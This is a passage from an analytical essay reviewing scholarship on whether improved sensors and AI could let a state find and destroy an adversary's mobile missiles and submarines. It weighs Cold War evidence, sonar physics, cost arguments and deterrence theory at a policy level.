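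This explains well why hiding is harder than it was, but it isn't the comparison that Carr and MacDonald asked for. The hider also still has an advantage, because only a few launchers need to survive. Cheap decoys can help those few survive by making the searcher spend time identifying them while the real launchers move. Lieber and Press suggested that an attacker might sometimes skip identification, because if North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, a large vehicle near a missile base might be enough to trigger a strike. That would save time, but the attacker would then use a weapon on every decoy it found.

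### What happened in past hunts

In the best-known hunt for mobile missiles, during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers and could not confirm destroying a single one. The Belfer Center brief acknowledges the coalition's "enormous difficulty", but presents it as a measure of how much sensors have improved since.

Long and Green went further and called the Scud hunt a misleading analogy. American intelligence had not mapped the launch sites and hiding places beforehand. Iraqi commanders sent orders by landline or courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, so it is easier to move and hide. The Scuds carried conventional warheads and could not reach the United States, and the pilots hunting them took few risks. The coalition also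 relied on aircraft, which are much slower than ballistic missiles, and on conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to the target than a nuclear warhead.

Years of mapping in peacetime would surely help a future search. Other parts of the argument are weaker. A government that feared a disarming strike could use couriers and landlines to reach its missile crews. Long and Green objected that this would leave the crews isolated and slow to retaliate, but a frightened government might accept that. An attacker that knew a target's location only roughly would have to cover a large area with nuclear warheads, whereas the low-casualty strikes that Lieber and Press described require a precise location.

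The Cold War record is better for the searchers, though much of it is still secret. In 1985, the year the SS-25 entered service, a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to target mobile missiles. Long and Green found several signs that American eavesdroppers had used coded radio traffic to locate the SS-24, a Soviet missile carried by train. They thought the same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25. Censors removed two pages on the National Security Agency's part in this work from an official history of the agency before its release.

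According to the same history, the programme aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. That might have limited the damage in a war that had already started, but it would have fallen well short of a disarming strike, since a quarter to a half of the missiles could have survived.

American tools have improved since then. Long and Green described stealthy drones, a system that combines intercepted signals from many sources to locate a transmitter, and ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks. They wrote that none of the analysts who thought mobile missiles untargetable had paid much attention to these tools. RQ-170 stealth drones flew over Iran and Pakistan undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. These flights show that drones can enter a country's airspace undetected, but following every launcher of an alerted force at once is a much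 bigger task.

### The dispute over submarines

In peacetime most mobile launchers sit in garrisons that an enemy already knows about. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attacker would therefore have to search only for a handful of submarines at sea. Missing one submarine would be much worse than missing one launcher, because a submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

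Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, which gives a precise position but only at limited range. Passive sonar listens for noise from the submarine itself. Early nuclear submarines made noise continuously because of their reactors and steam machinery, as CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* explains.

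At a certain depth, sound bounces within a layer of the ocean and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. From the 1950s the United States laid networks of underwater microphones to exploit this. The microphones gave only a rough position, so American aircraft and attack submarines then had to find and follow each Soviet submarine. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, and the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States, so the Americans knew where to wait. According to Long and Green, American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone. Lieber and Press wrote that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

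From the 1970s the Soviet navy had missiles with enough range to hit the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships could protect the submarines and the sea was too shallow for the deep sound layer. It also built quieter submarines. Lieber and Press stressed that this response took more than a decade, during which the fleet was vulnerable. They also judged that it greatly reduced the American advantage, though only tentatively, because the records are secret. The history supports their claim that submarines have been vulnerable, but it also shows that the Soviet Union, with determination, made its submarines much safer.

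Saperstein thought no improvement in sensors could overcome the physics of the deep ocean and prevent submarines from retaliating. Lieber and Press cited the Cold War record in reply, and added that new American submarines will have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China develop over the next 30 to 40 years.

Lieber and Press assumed that better listening and data processing would help submarine hunters again because they had helped before. In *New Era or New Error?*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019) objected that this ignored physical limits, and that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American submarines. They argued that any serious assessment has to start with the greatest distance at which a hunter could hear a submarine.

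The distance at which submarines can be heard falls quickly as they get quieter. In the simplest case, sound spreads equally in every direction and its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A submarine that is 10 decibels quieter emits a tenth of the sound intensity, so it can be heard at only about a third of the distance (1 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.32). If a listening post could detect the louder submarine 30 kilometres away, it would detect the quieter one at about 9.5 kilometres, and the navy would need ten times as many posts to cover the same area.

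Snyder and Pelopidas cited an estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the American Ohio-class submarine in the 1980s. If detection range varies with the square root of noise power, that 20-decibel spread means a tenfold difference in range. *The Economist*, in *See-through seas* (2022), put the noise of a modern missile submarine at less than a millionth of that made by the first ones, which by the same rule would cut the range to less than a thousandth. Better processing recovers some of the lost range by picking fainter sounds out of the background. The rule is only a rough guide because the ocean also bends and absorbs sound.

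The Cold War evidence only weakly supports the idea that today's American submarines are under threat, because the United States was trailing louder boats that had to pass through known waters. Ludvik similarly wrote that Lieber and Press could show how vulnerable submarines had been and might become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

*The Economist* reported that in a 2016 exercise, small solar-powered robots called Wave Gliders detected and tracked a British submarine. Robot boats towing listening equipment could cover much more sea than warships can, at far lower cost. But a submarine's owner has simple countermeasures, such as clearing the robots from a port with a tugboat and netting, or jamming their transmissions. Underwater drones also can't easily report what they detect. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, described physical limits on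 how far and how much such drones can communicate, and reported that the US Navy's large Orca drone was about five years behind schedule.

Climate change may also help submarines hide. NATO scientists modelled how warmer surface water bends sound downward and found that this could sharply reduce sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

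Experts still disagree about whether missile submarines will stay hidden in the long run. A panel at the Australian National University concluded in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances. Stefanick (2025) thought that, because of the geography of the oceans, new undersea technology was more likely to protect missile submarines than to pose a lasting threat to them. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. The two more recent assessments carry more weight, and Sanchez's most directly answers the question Snyder and Pelopidas raised, because he asked what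 each technology would add to detection.

Lieber and Press wrote in 2017 that China's submarines were still so noisy that experts expected China to need decades to build a survivable fleet. But a noisy submarine may be safe if it can reach its targets from waters that its own navy can keep clear of enemy ships and sensors, as the Soviet navy found.

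## Could advanced AI remove a country's ability to retaliate?

In 2017, Lieber and Press gave AI only a small role in their argument, as one of the advances that would add to the gains in accuracy and sensing. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), interpreted them as meaning that robotics and AI could let an attacker track an enemy's arsenal in real time and strike it quickly. But the published accounts of Lieber and Press's models describe warheads, silos, satellites and drones, with no separate allowance for AI, and Ludvik summarized the whole article without mentioning AI. Later writers have asked whether AI could make an attacker nearly certain of finding every weapon, which better sensors alone do not.

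### What AI offers the searcher and the hider

AI's clearest use for an attacker is sorting images. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy thought the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software to recognize them. Software that narrows down a launcher's possible locations also reduces the area an attacker has to bomb. At sea, it could combine faint traces of submarines that a human analyst would miss, using data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar.

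AI might also predict where a launcher will go next. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, the Yale strategist Bracken (2026) compared this to car insurance. Insurers offer drivers a discount for installing a phone app, then use its data to learn each driver's habits, including whether a teenager is driving. Bracken wrote that AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets that nobody could reliably track until recently. The analogy is weaker than it looks because drivers choose to carry the tracker, while a missile crew can leave its phones behind and change its routine when a crisis begins.

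Any software used for this search has a similar weakness, because it is trained on what the other side has allowed to be seen. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that false data can cause image-recognition networks to make mistakes with high confidence, and that an enemy can corrupt what a system learns by tampering with its training data. Peacetime pictures also can't prepare the software for decoys that a country has kept in storage.

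Defenders can use AI too. Edward Geist of RAND, a US research organization, argues that AI may make military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that denies attackers a clear view and so lets deterrence hold. A missile force might use AI to design decoys or to time its movements between satellite passes. Many defences need no AI, so a country that is far behind in AI can still use them. Lalwani mentioned netting over roads and dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy suggested playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

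### Early studies of the problem

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on a series of expert workshops and used the tracking of nuclear forces as one of its two main examples. In their summary, reproduced by the website OODA Loop, Geist and Lohn warned that AI could add to the strains on strategic stability by 2040 "even with only modest rates of technical progress". Strategic stability means that nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Part of the danger was how adversaries might perceive AI, since a country can fear for its deterrent long before losing it. In a 2018 magazine article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist added that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon.

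In response to Lieber and Press, Horowitz and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to make disarming strikes much more feasible. They objected that the 2017 argument assumes the enemy won't interfere with the attacker's sensors and data, which fits a surprise attack better than a conventional war that has escalated. They also argued that the attacker has to find and track every launcher at once, and act on the information before it goes out of date. AI can shorten the analysis but not the missile's flight, during which the launcher can drive away.

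Horowitz and colleagues described hunting a missile submarine as a chain of tasks that can take hours or even days. The hunter has to detect something, confirm that it is a missile submarine, track it and bring a weapon within range. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited battery life. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer, but are too slow to follow a submarine. Watching narrow straits would take fewer drones, but by their account only Chinese and British submarines have to pass through straits to reach their main targets, and China has mobile land-based missiles that cover the same targets. To disarm a country, the hunter would have to complete all these tasks for every submarine at almost the same time.

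AI has improved enormously since 2019, so Horowitz and colleagues' doubts about the maturity of machine learning are now dated. Their points about batteries, underwater communication and travel time have held up better, because these problems don't depend mainly on how capable AI is. They could still become easier to solve if AI speeds up hardware research.

### How big a lead, and for how long?

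In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. An attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading country could build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheaply while its rival still paid the old prices. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

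Pimpale illustrates the effect with missile defence. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The side building missiles has the advantage, because each missile costs less to build than to stop. If the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. The tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

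A tenfold fall in costs is also ambitious on Pimpale's own figures. He used the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as a guide to aerospace costs. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration took another 21 or 22 percent. If AI eliminated all of those costs, making and launching the product would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so overall costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

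Pimpale's partial answer is that bought-in components are expensive for the same reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects bigger savings in defence work because of its paperwork and security clearances. A tenfold fall in cost is therefore possible, but it requires savings throughout the supply chain.

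Cheap sensors are useful only if they can find submarines. Pimpale relies on radar and laser satellites to spot them and on underwater drones to follow them, but Sanchez expected satellites to bring no improvement in detection. This disagreement is about physics, so falling sensor costs do not settle it. Winter-Levy added that covering the oceans would mean placing some sensors in contested waters, where an enemy could sabotage them.

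Pimpale's case for low casualties has less support. He cites Lieber and Press to argue that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, but their simulation covered five invented sites in North Korea. An attack on Russia or China would involve hundreds of targets.

Winter-Levy described timing as a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes faster than they can adapt, they are vulnerable until they catch up. New missile defences and undersea sensor networks take years to build, and rivals can see them being built. Software that gets more out of intelligence a country already collects is much harder to notice. This is probably the most worrying case, since nobody can counter a breakthrough they don't know about. But a secret capability is of little use for coercion, and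 revealing it would prompt the other side to change how it hides its forces.

Bracken expects technological advantages to be brief because rivals copy them or find something better. The Cold War only partly supports this, since the Soviet navy was slow to protect its submarines. Winter-Levy judges that the United States still could not have carried out a complete disarming strike in those years.

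Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress, with AI going from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion. Even then, they expect delays because armed forces need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans. Past forecasts are a reason to take the fast case seriously. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, that an algorithm capable of mathematical research was about 45 years away, with estimates ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. Pimpale notes that AI had made discoveries in mathematics by 2026.

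### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Pimpale writes mostly about what an attacker could build, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on whether a leader would dare to use it. Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then risk the country on that belief without a trial, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine at once. Cyberattacks on command networks have the same problem, because a test against the real network might look like the start of a war.

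A first strike might not have to destroy every missile if interceptors could stop the few it missed. Interceptors would help much less against submarines, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If interceptors had a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 200 would be about 13 percent, and on average two would get through.

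Cutting a submarine off from its government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire back.

Some people think an attacker doesn't need near-certainty. The United States has long followed a policy of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI that let a country destroy 90 percent of an enemy's weapons would be valuable, even though the remaining 10 percent could do terrible harm. Winter-Levy called this a political question rather than a technological one. Lieber and Press had argued with Sauer and Wirtz over much the same point in 2007.

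Leaders have held back from attacking even when the odds were good. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the years when it alone had nuclear weapons. None of the past crises Ludvik records ended in a disarming strike either. He expects the restraints on leaders in those crises to become more important as nuclear forces become easier to destroy.

However, two of Ludvik's findings suggest that a large AI lead could weaken those restraints. The main restraint, conventional deterrence, is the fear of a damaging non-nuclear war, and a country far ahead in AI might expect to win such a war with little damage to itself. Governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal also strongly preferred to use conventional weapons. If AI made a conventional attack effective enough, they would lose one reason to hesitate. The historical record is therefore a better guide to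 rivals with similar technology than to a world where one country is far ahead.

### When belief runs ahead of the technology

Horowitz argues that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first, then may trust it too little when it disappoints them or causes accidents. With experience, their expectations become more accurate. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because leaders who overrate their AI surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. In one experiment he cites, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when reliable information contradicted it. This is evidence about equipment operators, and Horowitz acknowledges there is hardly any evidence yet about AI and nuclear forces.

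During the Cold War, the Soviet Union feared a greater American advantage than the United States had. The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare the strength of the two superpowers and warn if the United States was approaching decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' suspicions, so the program's results reinforced them. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared the exercise was cover for a nuclear attack. Lieber and Press acknowledged that the stalemate still held. The episode passed without a war, but it shows that a government can become more dangerous when it wrongly believes its rival has an advantage.

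A similar belief about AI could lead governments to keep forces on higher alert or let more commanders order a launch, as Horowitz and colleagues warned. Pimpale adds that they might build more warheads, rely more on launch on warning, or attack a rival's satellites and chip industry. Some of these steps would make a disarming strike harder, but they would also make accidental war more likely. Horowitz suspects that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be the most tempted to take risks with automation, because they have the least confidence in their ability to retaliate.

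### What AI strategies assume about retaliation

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if nuclear deterrence survives artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first country to build it will not rule the world, although it may win proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions. They define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, nuclear powers will take desperate measures to preserve it, whoever is ahead, and might rig their arsenals to fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. A weaker state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

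Goldstein and Salib were unsure which of these to expect. The AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligent AI would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib replied that the weapons are simple, scattered and not connected to a network, but acknowledged that hackers might reach the systems that transmit launch orders.

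A plan to dominate other nuclear powers through a decisive lead in AI can therefore work only if those powers can't retaliate, or at least believe they can't. Wealth alone is unlikely to be enough. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but still have little power to make it give up anything it cares about.

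Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against a national project to monopolize superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that rivals would sabotage any such project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), and describe it as a shared vulnerability that would exist alongside MAD.

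They do think AI could undermine nuclear forces. They mention a "transparent ocean" that would expose submarines, AI that might locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that would prevent an enemy from striking back. But they give these possibilities only a few sentences and do not estimate how likely each one is. They also list the "fog of war machine" among the weapons that might erode MAD, whereas Geist expects it to help deterrence survive.

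Under MAIM, a country that attacks its rival's data centres relies partly on its own nuclear weapons to limit the response, yet one of its main reasons for taking that risk is the fear that the rival's AI will eventually make those weapons useless. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, that fear is probably exaggerated, and the case for sabotage depends more on the other danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, that the rival will lose control of its AI.
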